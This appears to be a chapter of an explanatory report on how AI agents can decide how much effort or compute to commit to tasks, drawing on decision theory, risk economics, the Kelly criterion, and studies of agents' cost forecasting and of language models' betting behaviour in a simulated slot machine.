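Many published curves come from a method that needs less compute, which counts how many completed runs had succeeded by each point in time. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), OpenAI's Astra had solved 49.6% of scientific tasks after ten minutes, against 25.9% for Anthropic's Fable, but Fable overtook it after about half an hour. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2.0 percentage points and Qwen3.8 Max gained 30.2. These numbers are a fair guide to how an agent would do if it were cut off without warning, but a poor guide to how it would do if it had planned for ten minutes from the start. They also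 can't show that a failed run would never have succeeded with more time, as *OpenRUA* (2026) cautions about similar curves for robots.

### BAGEN: can agents forecast their own costs?

An agent facing a new task has no past runs of that task to learn from, so it must rely partly on its own judgement. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how good that judgement is. They had a model work through a task and logged the resources each turn used and the outcome. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the log up to that point and asked whether it could still finish within a budget. The model had to give either a range for the resources it still needed or answer "impossible". Asking afterwards kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the work.

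Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Search-R1 requires looking up several facts to answer a question, and SWE-bench consists of real software faults. In Warehouse, the model manages a company's stock within limits on money, time and storage space. They ran each model 64 times on SWE-bench and 128 times in each of the other environments.

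Success at a task was only weakly correlated with accuracy in estimating its cost (about 0.35). On Search-R1, Opus succeeded most often (75.8%), but its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost only 23.1% of the time. Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time, and its ranges contained the true remaining cost 36.5% of the time. So an operator can't assume that the model that succeeds most often will also estimate costs most accurately.

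For all 20 combinations of model and environment, when a predicted range missed the actual value, it was more often too low than too high. Within an environment, the weaker models tended to be more optimistic. Bai and colleagues found the same bias when they asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting. All eight models underestimated their use, and the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

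The models also detected failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Late warnings still have some value. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped at the first "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers during successful runs |
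|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The overall success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify that loss depends on the value of a success relative to the cost of the tokens. The savings were large on Warehouse and SWE-bench but close to zero on Search-R1, where runs were too short for a warning to help. The savings figures also exclude the cost of forecasting at every turn, which could be considerable. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, one forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2 but more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models.

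Training improved predictions of success much more than estimates of cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went from 25.5% to about 90% accuracy at predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed. Even after further training, its estimated cost ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

### What to write down before committing

Before committing anything, an agent should record its estimated chance of success at several levels of effort, including one well above what it expects to use, rather than a single success rate. If the data come from runs in which agents chose how long to work, it should also note this, because the chance of success may rise faster or slower with effort than the data suggest.

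The agent should also estimate a range for the remaining effort, assuming the task can be done. Because the evidence suggests that such estimates tend to be optimistic, it should compare its earlier ranges with the effort those tasks actually took, and widen or raise the new range accordingly.

The last estimate is the probability that the task is impossible for this agent, however much effort it spends. BAGEN's "impossible" is a different judgement, which counted as correct whenever that particular run failed to finish within its budget. Past results give a starting point, but they depend heavily on the agent. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, all 19 agents failed the same 55 of 500 tasks (11%), whereas the small agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare* failed 65% of its tasks in all eight runs. How easy a task looks is also an unreliable guide. Twelve of the 55 tasks needed changes of ten lines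 or fewer in a single file, and human reviewers had expected each to take less than an hour.

For example, an agent might record a 25% chance of success by 10 units of effort, 50% by 30 and 60% by 60. It might also record a 30% chance that the task is impossible, and estimate that the task would likely need 3 to 75 units if it is possible. If the agent has spent 30 units without success, these estimates imply that the chance the task is impossible has doubled to 60%, and that another 30 units would have only a 20% chance of succeeding.

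## Choosing how much to commit to one task or several

An agent that has recorded even a few points on its success curve can roughly decide how much effort to commit. The last section ended with estimates of a 25% chance of success by 10 units of effort, 50% by 30 and 60% by 60. If the prize is worth 100 units of effort, going from 10 to 30 adds 25 units to the expected prize and takes 20 more units of effort, so it is worthwhile. Going from 30 to 60 adds only 10 and takes 30 more, so the agent should commit 30 of the three amounts considered.

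An agent that has the whole curve can make this comparison one unit at a time. For now, we assume that the agent commits everything up front and cares only about the average result, not about risk.

### The marginal condition

Let c be the cost of one unit of effort. The net value of committing e units is then V × p(e) − c × e. The slope of the success curve, written p'(e), is the rate at which a little more effort raises the chance of success. If V × p'(e) is greater than c, the next unit adds more to the expected prize than it costs, and the agent should add it. If V × p'(e) is less than c, the agent has already gone too far. At the best commitment the two are equal:

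V × p'(e) = c

Economists call the left side the marginal return and the right side the marginal cost. In the running example, V is 100, c is 1 and the slope is exp(−e/25)/25, so the condition becomes 4 × exp(−e/25) = 1, which gives e = 25 ln 4, or about 34.7 units. At that level, the chance of success is 0.75 and the net value is 75 − 34.7 = 40.3.

For any other prize on this curve, the best commitment is 25 ln(V/25c), which leaves a chance of failure of 25c/V. If the prize doubles to 200, the agent should therefore commit about 17 more units, which halves the chance of failure from 25% to 12.5%. If the prize is worth 25 or less, the agent should commit nothing, because even the first unit costs more than it adds.

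An agent can commit too much if it looks at the average return per unit instead of what the last unit adds. Committing 60 units gives an expected prize of 90.9, or about 1.5 per unit, which is more than the 1 that each unit must add to be worth committing. But the sixtieth unit adds only about 0.4. The average is still high because the earlier units added much more.

Computer scientists have long applied this reasoning to computation. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) proposed weighing the benefit of further computation against the disadvantages of acting on a partial result. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) derives the formula above for a language model that buys tokens, with an extra term that caps accuracy. The curve fits small models closely once it includes a minimum number of tokens needed for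 any success. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model needed about 1,000 tokens before it got any competition mathematics problems right, and its fitted curve levelled off at 92%. Like the *ScienceIDE* figures, these curves come from completed runs, so they may mislead an agent that plans for a small budget.

V must be the value to whoever pays for the effort. Sreenivas and Larson consider an agent that pays for its own tokens and receives only a share of what the answer is worth to its client. With a half share in the running example, the agent would commit 17.3 units and succeed half the time. By their formula, a half share is also the best offer the client can make. The agent and client together then net 32.7, compared with 40.3 for someone who paid all the costs and kept the whole prize.

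### S-shaped curves and all-or-nothing commitments

The marginal condition holds wherever net value is flat, which includes troughs as well as peaks. A peak also requires the *second-order condition*, V × p''(e) < 0, meaning that the marginal return is falling. The marginal return always falls on the exponential curve, but on an S-shaped curve it rises before it falls, because early effort makes later effort more productive.

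Take the curve

p(e) = e² / (e² + 900)

which reaches 50% at 30 units and is steepest at about 17. With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the marginal condition has two solutions. At 43.6 units, the chance of success is 68% and the net value is 24.3. At 4.7 units, the chance of success is 2.4% and the net value is −2.3, which is a trough. An agent that started there and tried spending slightly less would find that this helped, and it would end up at zero.

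| Effort e | Chance of success | Net value, V = 50 | Net value, V = 60 | Net value, V = 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.7% | −3.6 | −3.4 | −2.3 |
| 10 | 10.0% | −5.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 30.8% | −4.6 | −1.5 | 10.8 |
| 30 | 50.0% | −5.0 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 43.6 | 67.9% | −9.7 | −2.9 | 24.3 |
| 60 | 80.0% | −20.0 | −12.0 | 20.0 |

An agent that finds a commitment passing both tests must still compare it with committing nothing. With a prize of 50, a commitment of about 23.6 units passes both tests, but the agent would lose 4.5 on average. That amount is better than committing slightly more or slightly less, but those nearby amounts also lose on average.

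The net value is positive only if the prize V is greater than e + 900/e, which has a minimum of 60 at e = 30. If the prize is worth less than 60, the agent should commit nothing. Just above 60, the best commitment jumps to about 30 units. No prize makes 10 or 20 units the right amount. Srivastava and Bullo prove more generally, in *Hybrid Combinatorial Optimization*, that for S-shaped curves with a constant unit cost, the best commitment is either zero or an amount past the steepest point of the curve.

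This counts against the common cautious approach of starting with a small trial. With a prize of 100, every commitment below 10 units loses money on average, and 5 units is about the worst choice of any up to 90. A small trial makes sense only if it gives the agent information it will use to decide whether to continue. For example, the power-electronics model almost always failed until its token budget doubled, so anyone unwilling to fund the larger budget would have done better not to run it at all.

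Required preparation has the same effect on an otherwise ordinary curve. If the running example needs 10 units of preparation before the exponential curve begins, the best commitment rises by 10, to 44.7, and the net value falls by 10, to 30.3. But the smallest prize worth pursuing rises from 25 to about 54, and at that prize the best commitment jumps from nothing to almost 30.

### Dividing a fixed budget

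Now suppose the agent has 40 units and two tasks, worth 100 and 50, both on the running curve. If the next unit would add more to one task than to the other, moving a unit across would raise the total. The best split therefore equalises the marginal returns:

4 × exp(−e₁/25) = 2 × exp(−e₂/25)

This makes e₁ larger than e₂ by 25 ln 2, or 17.3. The two must add up to 40, so the larger task gets 28.7 units and the smaller one 11.3. The combined expected prize is 86.5, compared with 82.6 for an equal split and 79.8 for putting everything into the larger task.

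The agent can reach the same answer by allocating effort gradually. The first unit is worth 4 in the larger task and 2 in the smaller, so the agent puts all its effort into the larger task until the marginal return there falls to 2, which takes 17.3 units. After that, it splits each further unit equally between the two. Search theorists plan the same way. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes sending effort wherever the rate of return is currently highest and gradually lowering the acceptable rate until the effort runs out.

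At the best split, one more unit committed to either task would raise the total by about 1.27. Economists call this amount the *shadow price* of the budget. Committing a unit gives up only 1, so the agent would gain from a larger budget. Further increases would stop helping at 52 units, where the marginal return in both tasks is 1. If the agent had 60 units and could keep what it didn't spend, it should leave 8 unused.

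*ZEBRA* (2026) applies this method to the phases of a single task. The AI model in charge estimates a success curve for each phase once, before any work begins, and the rest is calculated from those curves. The method can add the phases' results or, if the task needs every phase to succeed, multiply them. The curves are probably its weak point, since models are poor at forecasting even their own costs.

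Dividing effort among tasks is harder when they differ in difficulty than when they differ in value. The hardest tasks don't always deserve the most effort. Suppose an agent must decide in advance how to divide 12 attempts among three equally valuable problems, with a 50%, 25% and 2% chance of success per attempt. If p is a problem's chance of success per attempt, then after k attempts, one more adds p × (1 − p)^k to the chance of solving it. Always choosing the attempt that adds the most gives the first row below.

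| Rule | Attempts at the 50% problem | At the 25% problem | At the 2% problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal marginal returns | 4 | 8 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.70 |
| More for harder problems | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1.55 |

Giving harder problems more attempts is right up to a point. The 25% problem should get more attempts than the 50% problem, but the agent shouldn't try the 2% problem until it has 15 attempts to distribute.

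In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing language models' computation and found at least 13 that give the hardest problems the most attempts. Bae then tested rules of this type on stored answers, mostly from older open models. The best published rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal shares on benchmarks that a model mostly solves, but at most 13% on benchmarks that it mostly fails, even though Bae supplied the true success rates. Equalising marginal returns did better, but only with good information. Using a similar model's past results, it solved an extra 3.3 to 6.6% of mathematics problems for the weakest models, but made almost no difference on coding problems for Llama-3-70B. With only the official difficulty ratings, every rule gained about 0.7 points.

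### When to concentrate on one task

On the exponential curve, the agent should put its whole budget into one task only when that task is much more valuable or more responsive than the others, or when the budget is small. In the example with prizes of 100 and 50, the agent should put nothing into the task worth 50 if the budget is under 17.3 units. If the tasks are identical, it should always split the budget equally.

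When the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, an agent may do best to pursue one of two equally good tasks and abandon the other. Suppose each task is worth 100 and succeeds with probability p(e) = e²/(e² + 900), where e is the effort spent on it. With a budget of 40, putting everything into one task gives an expected prize of 64, while splitting the budget equally gives 61.5. With a budget of 60, concentrating gives 80 and splitting gives 100. Splitting becomes better once the budget exceeds about 42. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) gives the rule for any number of identical tasks, which is to divide the budget B equally among m tasks, with m chosen to maximize m × p(B/m).

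When the tasks differ, the agent has to choose which ones to drop, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Udell and Boyd (2014), in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids*, prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But when there is only one budget to divide, their algorithm usually gets close to the best answer in a few steps, and a simpler one from Srivastava and Bullo guarantees at least half of the best possible value. In one of Udell and Boyd's examples, a bidder divides a budget among 36 goods, and the solution for nearly every good was either a bid high enough to reach the flattening part of the curve or the lowest bid allowed.

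Not knowing where the thresholds are is a worse problem. *Online Budget Allocation with Censored Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2025) considers an agent that repeatedly divides a budget between tasks and learns from the results. If each task succeeds only above some unknown amount of effort, every learning method has cases, even with just two tasks, where its average loss never shrinks, so the agent needs some prior idea of how effort affects each task's chance of success.

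### The outside option

So far, c has been the price of effort. But an agent that is short of time or computation also gives up whatever else it could have done with them. The *outside option* is the value of the best other use of the same effort. If that use would return 2 per unit, c is 2 even if the agent bought the effort for 1, because it pays the 1 either way. If that use would return less than the price, the agent would do better not to buy effort for it, so c is still the price.

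In the running example, raising c from 1 to 2 cuts the best commitment from 34.7 units to 17.3. The change is more abrupt with the S-shaped curve, where only the ratio of V to c matters and the work is worthwhile only if that ratio is above 60. With a prize of 100, the best commitment therefore drops from 30 units to nothing when c reaches about 1.67. So an agent can be right to abandon a task that hasn't changed, because something better has come up. When OpenAI moved agents to the Navier–Stokes problem, it raised the question of whether to continue each of the other problems they had been working on.

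The outside option can also be the other tasks in the queue. Srivastava and colleagues studied a person who checks security-camera feeds, each of which loses value until the person has dealt with it. Suppose four identical tasks are waiting, each worth 100 on the S-shaped curve, and each loses 0.5 per unit of time until the agent finishes or drops it. While the agent works on the first task, the four together lose 2 per unit of time, which is too much for that task to be worth doing. The agent should drop it and give the remaining three about 33, 44 and 62 units, in that order, because fewer tasks are waiting behind each one.

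Sometimes the alternative to a task is a whole project instead of a rate per unit. If accepting the task means turning down a project that would net 30, the marginal condition stays the same, but the agent should accept only if the task's best net value is above 30. The agent should therefore accept the running example, which nets 40.3 at best, and decline the S-shaped task, which nets at most 24.3.

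### What a misjudged curve costs

A commitment near the best one does almost as well. In the running example, committing 25% too little loses 1.7 of the possible 40.3, and committing 25% too much loses 1.3. This is a familiar result in decision research. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, v. Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) argue that expected value is inevitably quite flat near its peak, and Chintagunta (1993) examines the same "flat maximum principle" in firms' spending on advertising.

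But an agent that misjudges the curve may not end up near the peak. The next table shows what happens if the running task takes 25 units on average but the agent expects a different average.

| Agent's belief about the average effort required | Commitment | Loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12.5 (half the truth) | 26.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 (twice the truth) | 34.7 | 0 |
| 75 (three times the truth) | 21.6 | 4.1 |
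| 100 (four times the truth) | 0 | 40.3 |

Doubling the estimate happens to leave the commitment unchanged because two effects cancel out. Each unit seems to help less, but using up the chance of success also seems to take more units. The harmful mistake is to conclude that the task isn't worth starting.

An overconfident agent can lose a lot when the task may be impossible. If there is only a 20% chance that the task is possible, the best commitment is zero, but an agent that feels sure it is possible will commit 34.7 units and lose 19.7 on average. On the S-shaped curve with a prize of 100, an agent that thinks 30 units give an even chance of success when the true figure is 60 will lose 9. An agent that gives up because it thinks the figure is above 50 when it is really 30 forgoes a gain of 24.3. Whether it is safer to lean towards confidence or caution depends on which mistake the agent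 is more likely to make.

The net payoff doesn't always have a flat peak. If a task is worth 100 units and takes exactly 25, committing 25 nets 75, committing 30 nets 70, and committing 24 loses all 24. When there is a sharp threshold and the agent is unsure where it lies, the agent should usually err toward committing too much.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight AI models at different effort settings and found that both too much and too little effort could be wasteful. On tasks that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on such software problems, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. But GPT-5.6-luna cost more than four times as much with reasoning off as at the "low" setting, and took an average of 21.5 steps instead of 5.4. Models also failed some tasks at higher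 settings that they had solved at lower ones, though each agent task was run only once per setting, so some of these reversals were chance.

Whether spending an extra 97 cents is a serious error depends on V, the value of a working repair. If V is $100, the higher setting covers its extra cost by raising the chance of success by about one percentage point, but if V is $2, the increase would have to be nearly 50 percentage points.

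## Adjusting the commitment for risk and limited funds

So far, the agent has cared only about its average result. An agent that dislikes risk, or has little money to lose, should often put in less effort than that agent would. More effort makes failure less likely, but the agent pays for it even if the task fails.

### Making a loss smaller or less likely

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished *self-insurance*, which makes a possible loss smaller, from *self-protection*, which makes it less likely but doesn't change its size. Courbage, Rey and Treich's *Prevention and precaution* gives sprinklers as an example of self-insurance against fire and stronger locks as an example of self-protection against burglary. Good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe. For a research agent, the loss is the prize it fails to win. Computation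 that makes finding a proof more likely is self-protection, and keeping partial results that have value even without the proof is self-insurance.

An agent is *risk-averse* if each extra unit of money is worth less to it the more it already has. More risk-averse agents buy more self-insurance because, like an insurance policy, it moves money from the good outcome to the bad one. Self-protection takes money from both outcomes. It "decreases income in all states equally", as Ehrlich and Becker write in a passage quoted in *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024).

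Suppose the research agent has funds w, spends e and may win a prize V. It ends with w + V − e if it succeeds and w − e if it fails. If u is its utility function, the best effort satisfies this first-order condition:

p'(e) × [u(w + V − e) − u(w − e)] = p(e) × u'(w + V − e) + (1 − p(e)) × u'(w − e)

The left side is the benefit of a little more effort, the rate at which effort raises the chance of success multiplied by the difference in utility between success and failure. The right side is the cost. The agent gives up one more unit of money whether it succeeds or fails, so the cost is the average of u', the value of that unit to the agent, across the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent's utility is simply the amount of money it has, the difference in utility equals V, u' is always 1, and the condition becomes V × p'(e) = 1, as in the last section.

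### Why a more risk-averse agent may spend less

We can compare two agents by scaling their utilities so that the difference between success and failure is the same for both. The more risk-averse agent then values a unit of money more after a failure, and less after a success, than the other agent does. If failure is unlikely, the lower value gets more weight, so effort seems cheaper to the more risk-averse agent and it spends more. If failure is likely, effort seems more expensive and it spends less. Peter credits Jullien, Salanié and Salanié with proving in 1999 that the switch happens at some threshold probability. The threshold depends on both agents' preferences, which makes the result hard to test.

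Greater risk aversion can favour either more or less effort because effort uses resources even when the attempt fails. A client who hires a lawyer on a contingency fee pays the fee only if the case succeeds. If a research agent could buy computation on the same terms, greater risk aversion would always favour more effort, because the effort would not make failure any worse.

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt found an exact threshold in 1985 for *quadratic utility*, where an agent cares only about the mean and variance of its final wealth. Such an agent spends more than a risk-neutral one if the chance of failure is below one half, and less if it is above. At the risk-neutral agent's best effort, a little more effort doesn't change the average result, so only its effect on the variance matters. The variance equals V² times the chance of success times the chance of failure, which is largest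 when the two chances are equal. More effort lowers the chance of failure, so it reduces the variance if that chance is already below one half and increases it if the chance is above. In the running example, the risk-neutral agent's chance of failure is 25/V, so the switch comes at a prize of 50.

The table below compares a long shot with a near-certainty. In both cases, the prize is 100 and effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The last row is for an agent with funds of 100 and logarithmic utility, which means it values doubling its wealth equally whether it is rich or poor.

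| | Long shot | Near-certainty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of success without the effort | 5% | 85% |
| Chance of success with the effort | 15% | 95% |
| Standard deviation without the effort | 21.8 | 35.7 |
| Standard deviation with the effort | 35.7 | 21.8 |
| Most that a risk-neutral agent would pay | 10 | 10 |
| Most that the logarithmic agent would pay | 7.2 | 12.7 |

If the effort costs 10, the risk-neutral agent is indifferent in both cases. The logarithmic agent should turn down the long shot, because it would probably lose the 10 and win nothing, but it should pay to make the near-certainty safer. Menegatti (2012), in *New results on optimal prevention of risk averse agents*, calls this general pattern "more accentuated" choices. A risk-averse agent spends even less on prevention than a risk-neutral one when the risk-neutral amount is small, and even more when that amount is large.

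An operator therefore can't make an AI agent more careful on every task by making it more risk-averse. Peter reports a strong version of this result, which Sweeney and Beard proved in 1992. For any two agents that maximise expected utility, there is one relationship between effort and risk for which the first agent spends more, and another for which the second does.

Funds matter too. The next table shows the best effort in the running example, with its prize of 100, for agents that can't borrow.

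| Funds | Risk-neutral effort | Logarithmic effort | Logarithmic agent's chance of failure | Its funds after a failure |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 20 | 8.6 | 71% | 11.4 |
| 40 | 34.7 | 25.0 | 37% | 15.0 |
| 60 | 34.7 | 35.0 | 25% | 25.0 |
| 100 | 34.7 | 38.2 | 22% | 61.8 |
| 1,000 | 34.7 | 35.3 | 24% | 964.7 |

With funds of 20, the risk-neutral agent spends everything, since even the twentieth unit adds 1.8 to the expected prize. The logarithmic agent spends less than half, because being left with nothing after a failure would be infinitely bad for it. With funds of 100, the logarithmic agent spends more than the risk-neutral one. With funds of 1,000, the prize is so small relative to its wealth that risk hardly matters. So an agent with modest reserves may have good reason to spend more than either a poor agent or a rich one.

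These calculations rely on expected utility having a single peak as effort rises. Peter (2025) warns in *The Self-Protection Problem* that it can have more than one peak, even with only two outcomes. The agent therefore needs the same checks as for an S-shaped curve.

### Prudence and the timing of the cost

Mean and variance don't measure how bad the worst outcome is. In an example adapted from Peter, with a prize instead of a loss, an agent has funds of 100 and a 35% chance of winning another 100. It can spend 30 to raise that chance to 65%. Without the effort, it ends with 200 (35% of the time) or 100 (65%). With the effort, it ends with 170 (65%) or 70 (35%). The mean is 135 and the standard deviation about 47.7 either way, so an agent with quadratic utility is indifferent, even though the effort lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70.

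Economists call an agent *prudent* if the third derivative of its utility function is positive, which means it minds risk more when the risk falls on its poorer outcomes. A prudent agent also saves more when its future income becomes uncertain. Logarithmic and square-root utilities are both prudent. Every prudent agent would decline the effort in Peter's example, no matter how risk-averse it is.

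Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, conclude that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies". If a risk-neutral agent would choose an effort that leaves an even chance of loss, every prudent agent chooses less. If that chance is below one half, risk aversion raises effort and prudence lowers it. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, show that a prudent agent still exerts more effort than a risk-neutral one when its degree of prudence is positive, falls as wealth rises, and is below a threshold that doesn't depend on its utility function. The threshold depends on how much effort reduces the variance compared with how much it worsens the skew towards bad outcomes.

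Laboratory evidence fits the prediction about prudence better than the one about risk aversion. Peter cites two experiments, published in 2017 and 2019, in which more prudent people protected themselves less and risk aversion had no effect. In a third, from 2021, prudence also reduced self-protection, but risk aversion increased it, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half. In the 2019 experiment, people's choices violated expected utility, and a model in which they misjudge probabilities explained the data better. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the literature's biggest shortcoming.

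The result about prudence can reverse when the agent pays before the period in which it faces the risk. Menegatti (2009), in *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model*, considers an agent that pays for prevention out of this period's income and may suffer a loss in the next. A prudent agent wants more wealth in the period when it bears a risk. Effort reduces wealth in that period in the one-period model, but in the two-period model it takes money from the safe period and raises average wealth in the risky one, so prudence favours more effort. With an even chance of loss, the prudent agent does more than the risk-neutral agent. The comparison assumes that the risk-neutral agent's average consumption is the same in both periods, so that neither agent has another reason to move money between periods.

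But saving is a more direct way to prepare for the risky period. Peter has shown that when agents can save and borrow freely, Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again, because prudent agents save more and prevent less. A laboratory that pays for computation from this year's budget and learns the result next year might therefore spend more if it can't carry money over. Menegatti (2018) shows in *Prudence and Different Kinds of Prevention* that when agents can act both in advance and at the time of the risk, prudence increases the early effort and reduces the late effort under some conditions on the probability of loss.

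### The Kelly criterion for repeated bets

An agent that repeatedly stakes part of its funds has another reason to limit each stake, even if it isn't averse to risk. Suppose it bets a fraction f of its funds on each toss of a coin at even payoffs, so a win multiplies its funds by 1 + f and a loss multiplies them by 1 − f. One win and one loss together multiply its funds by (1 + f)(1 − f), or 1 − f², which is less than 1. Larger stakes increase this net loss, and the agent needs extra wins to recover it.

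Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed how a gambler with advance information can make money grow exponentially at the greatest possible rate. The resulting rule, the *Kelly criterion*, is to maximise the average logarithm of wealth. Logarithms enter because returns multiply from bet to bet, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. At even payoffs and a fixed probability p of winning, the growth rate is

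p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

and the best stake is f = 2p − 1. If a win pays r times the stake, the best stake is p − (1 − p)/r, and the agent shouldn't bet if this is negative. For the 60% coin that Haghani and Dewey used, the best stake is 20% of the balance, which makes money grow by about 2% per flip. At 40% the typical player slowly loses money, even though the average gain per flip has doubled.

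*Managing losses in exotic horse race wagering* (2015) notes that a Kelly bettor never risks complete ruin if bets can be any fraction of a unit, but has about a 10% chance of falling to a tenth of their current wealth. Many professional investors therefore use *fractional Kelly*, staking only part of the recommended amount. According to *KellyBench* (2026), the horse-race bettor Bill Benter did this because the probabilities were only estimates, and he also limited his stakes because large bets would move the market.

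Kelly's rule gives a constant fraction because the possible winnings from a coin bet scale with the bettor's funds. Most research doesn't scale this way, since a laboratory with twice the money can't win twice the prize for the same proof. So in the table of funds above, the logarithmic agent commits 58% of its funds when it has 60 units and 3.5% when it has 1,000.

### When the stake moves the odds

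Now suppose that an investor backs a long series of ventures at even payoffs, and a larger stake makes each venture more likely to succeed by paying for better staff. Let the chance of success be

p(f) = 0.55 + 0.1f

An investor that assumes its chance of success is always 55% stakes 10% of its funds. It finds that it wins 56% of the time, raises its stake to 12%, finds a slightly higher success rate, and raises the stake again. It settles at 12.5%, where the chance of success is 56.25% and Kelly's rule gives the same 12.5% stake.

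That stake is still too small, because at every step the investor treats the current odds as given. An investor that counts its own influence puts p(f) into the growth formula before maximising it, which gives

0.1 × ln((1 + f)/(1 − f)) + p(f)/(1 + f) − (1 − p(f))/(1 − f) = 0

The last two terms are the ordinary Kelly condition, and they cancel at a stake of 12.5%. The first term, the benefit from improving the odds, is still positive there, so the investor should stake more. The best stake is about 16.6%, which raises typical growth from 0.79% to 0.84% per venture. The next section covers the same gap in forecasts, between a choice that fits the odds it produces and the choice that does best.

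Sometimes a larger stake worsens the odds. If the chance of winning is p(f) = 0.55 − 0.1f, an investor that repeatedly adjusts to the current odds settles at a stake of 8.3%, but the best stake is about 7.1%. At a racetrack, a large bet on a horse lowers the payout rather than the chance of winning, because winners share the losers' money and each unit bet on that horse then pays less. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) treats the payout as fixed and describes this as reasonable for modest bettors in major markets. The assumption doesn't hold for very large bets.

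Overestimating one's influence is much more dangerous than ignoring it. In the next table, the true curve is always 0.55 + 0.1f, but the investor may believe its stake has a different effect.

| Believed effect of the stake | Chosen stake | Actual chance of success | Typical growth per venture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 56.0% | 0.70% |
| 0.1f (correct) | 16.6% | 56.7% | 0.84% |
| 0.2f | 40.7% | 59.1% | −1.2% |
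| 0.3f | 82% | 63.2% | −22% |

An investor that ignores its stake's effect on the odds loses about a sixth of its growth. One that believes the effect is twice its true size loses money in the long run, even though it wins 59% of the time. The error compounds because the investor expects a larger stake to improve the odds, which seems to justify staking even more, so the recommended stake rises faster than the believed effect. Any real venture also has a minimum cost, and an investor whose funds fall below it can no longer invest, even though its money would never reach exactly zero if stakes were perfectly divisible.

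Fractional Kelly is a good defence against this mistake. If the investor that estimates its effect at twice the true size stakes half of what it calculates, or about 20%, its funds grow by 0.79% per venture, nearly the best possible rate. Halving the stake when the estimate is correct reduces growth to about 0.63%, a small loss by comparison. An agent that can't measure its influence well should therefore start with the stake it would choose if its effort didn't change the odds, and raise it only as evidence of its influence comes in.

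### Loss chasing in language models

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested how language models choose stakes in a game where effort doesn't change the odds. Each model started with $100 at a simulated slot machine and could bet again or stop after each round. The machine had a 30% chance of paying three times the bet, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. Kelly's formula gives a stake of minus 5% of the balance, so the right choice is to stop immediately. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose an amount from $5 to $100, up to its balance.

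Lee and colleagues combined these two betting rules with 32 prompts. Some prompts included the odds or the payout, a suggestion that there was a hidden pattern, or an instruction for the model to set itself a target or maximise its reward. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule.

| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with chosen bets |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
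| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |

A fixed $10 bet makes it hard to lose $100 quickly, so part of this difference could come from the size of the bets. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with three of the models, in which the fixed bet equalled the most a model could choose. At every limit from $10 to $70, the models on average still went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

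The models also raised their stakes after losses. When they chose their own bets, the share of the balance they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss, compared with 10% for fixed bets. The share rose for fixed bets only because the balance shrank, since $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100. Both averages count any fall in the share as zero, so they overstate the typical change, but the gap between them is still large. The share also rose by 28% after a single win.

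An experiment with Llama 3.1 8B suggests that repeated betting causes more bankruptcies than large bets do. With a fixed $70 stake, the model went bankrupt in 2% of games, and it often avoided bankruptcy by declining to play or stopping after its first loss. When it chose a stake once and had to keep it, it went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could choose a new stake every round, it went bankrupt in 85% of games, although its average bet was only $31. In those games, it played about 16 rounds per game and always bet again after its first loss.

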